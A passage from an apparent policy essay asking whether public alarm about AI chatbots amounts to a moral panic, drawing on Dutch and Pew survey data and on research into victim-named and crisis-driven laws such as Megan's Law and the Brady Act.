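Comics publishers and video distributors denied that their products were dangerous, but heads of AI companies have warned of catastrophe. Luccioni and LaCroix consider these warnings self-serving. Still, they weaken the forecast that the AI industry will first deny the danger and then write a code to escape legislation. Companies may not accept every rule, however. OpenAI has asked Congress for safety requirements while disputing in court that ChatGPT caused a teenager's death.

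### Has there been an AI panic?

The best direct test is *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed the same panel of adults in the Netherlands repeatedly between January and October 2023, the first months of ChatGPT's fame. The researchers also collected 2,056 Dutch news articles that mentioned ChatGPT and used software to rate each sentence about it as negative, neutral or positive. They estimated what coverage each person had seen from the outlets that person usually read and what those outlets had published in the four weeks before each survey.

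The researchers had predicted a growing panic about ChatGPT but did not find one. The share of people who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56 to 88 per cent. News coverage rose at first and then declined, and the share of negative sentences fell. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (better), the average answer was 3.58 at the start and 3.59 at the end. People who saw more coverage were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed, but the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on their opinions.

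An average below 4 is mildly negative. *Has the AI Revolution Started Yet?* (2024), an earlier Dutch survey of 1,489 adults, also found that people expected ChatGPT's impact to be large and negative. Both results suggest steady pessimism rather than panic. Newspapers elsewhere may have reacted more strongly. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites an analysis of headlines that found more coverage and more negative sentiment after ChatGPT's launch, especially in the regional press.

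The Dutch researchers suggest that a panic might come later, once children used chatbots more, and the timing of later events fits this. Their survey ended a year before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) traces the first press report of psychosis linked to ChatGPT to *Rolling Stone* in May 2025, after which such stories became much more common. The Dutch study therefore shows that a famous new technology need not cause a panic in its first year, but it ended too early to cover the alarm that produced the laws of 2025.

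The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, then 52 per cent in 2023, 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's definition of a moral panic requires a sudden rise in concern followed by a quick fall, and these figures show only the rise. Concern was high in 2025, and members of Congress almost all agreed about sexual deepfakes, but nobody can measure the harm from chatbots well enough to say whether the alarm over them is disproportionate.

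### Do laws made after shocking events work worse?

AI laws can also be compared with laws that follow a shocking event, whatever their subject. The usual criticism of such laws is that legislators act before they understand the cause, as the Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues about financial crises in *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2013). *Patterns of Lawmaking* (2017), a study of 11,584 American federal laws, found that Congress passes laws faster in a crisis and that those laws are longer. It attributes the extra length to legislators attaching unrelated proposals to a bill that is sure to pass.

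Laws named after victims follow a different pattern. Fanarraga (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, examined all 47 such federal laws passed between 1990 and 2019. On average, nearly five years passed between the event and the first bill with the victim's name, although Fanarraga had expected to find rushed work. Excluding the 2008 law named after Emmett Till, who was murdered in 1955, the average was 3.7 years. Once introduced, the successful bills took 286 days to become law, compared with 213 for federal laws in general.

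Victims' names seem to help older proposals pass. In 26 of the 47 cases, Congress had already rejected or ignored a very similar bill that named no victim, and in three cases such a bill was older than the event itself. This strongly supports Birkland's view that advocates bring a ready solution to a new tragedy. It does not prove that the name made the difference, because Fanarraga studied only bills that passed. Histories of panics have a similar gap, since they leave out alarms that led to no law.

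Megan's Law is the best-studied example. In 1994 a man with two previous convictions for sexual offences murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in New Jersey. The state passed a law within months, and in 1996 Congress required every state to tell communities about sex offenders living among them or risk losing federal money. *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification* (Zgoba and Mitchell, 2021) combined 18 studies covering 474,640 people released from prison or jail and found no significant effect on reoffending. One reason is that the law targets people with previous convictions, like Megan's killer, but a New York study found that about 95 per cent of arrests for sexual offences involved first-time offenders. Even a register that stopped every repeat offender would have prevented only about one arrest in twenty. Chatbot laws that cover only companion apps have a similar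 weakness, since most teenagers use general-purpose chatbots.

Other victims' laws have done somewhat better. The Brady Act of 1993, named after a press secretary shot in 1981, introduced background checks for handgun buyers. Fanarraga cites research linking it to fewer gun suicides among people over 55, but not to fewer murders.

These findings do not show that event-driven laws work worse than others, because plenty of calmly drafted laws also fail. A fair test would compare laws on similar problems, some passed after a shock and some not, and researchers do not seem to have done this on any scale. In one small comparison from Ukraine, *Legislation At the Tank's Point* found that parliament had since amended two-thirds of the 51 laws it adopted in March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion, but only five of 27 laws from March 2021. The emergency laws evidently needed more changes,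 but a war is a weak parallel to a scandal, and amending a law may improve it.

A law's popularity doesn't show whether it works. In *The Public's Perception of Crime Control Theater Laws*, Krauss, Cook and colleagues asked 540 people about ten crime laws. Research had found five of them ineffective, including sex offender registers, and people supported those five more than the others.

Such laws can also last. Logan (2025), in *The Perils of Panicked Legislation*, reports that American courts have rejected most challenges to the registers, although some states have trimmed them. Logan thinks "moral panic" is a poor description here, because sexual violence does grave harm even if the law does little to prevent it. He attributes the registers' survival more to political inertia than to continuing panic. In a survey he cites, 60 per cent of legislators thought the laws worked but could not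 name any research showing this.
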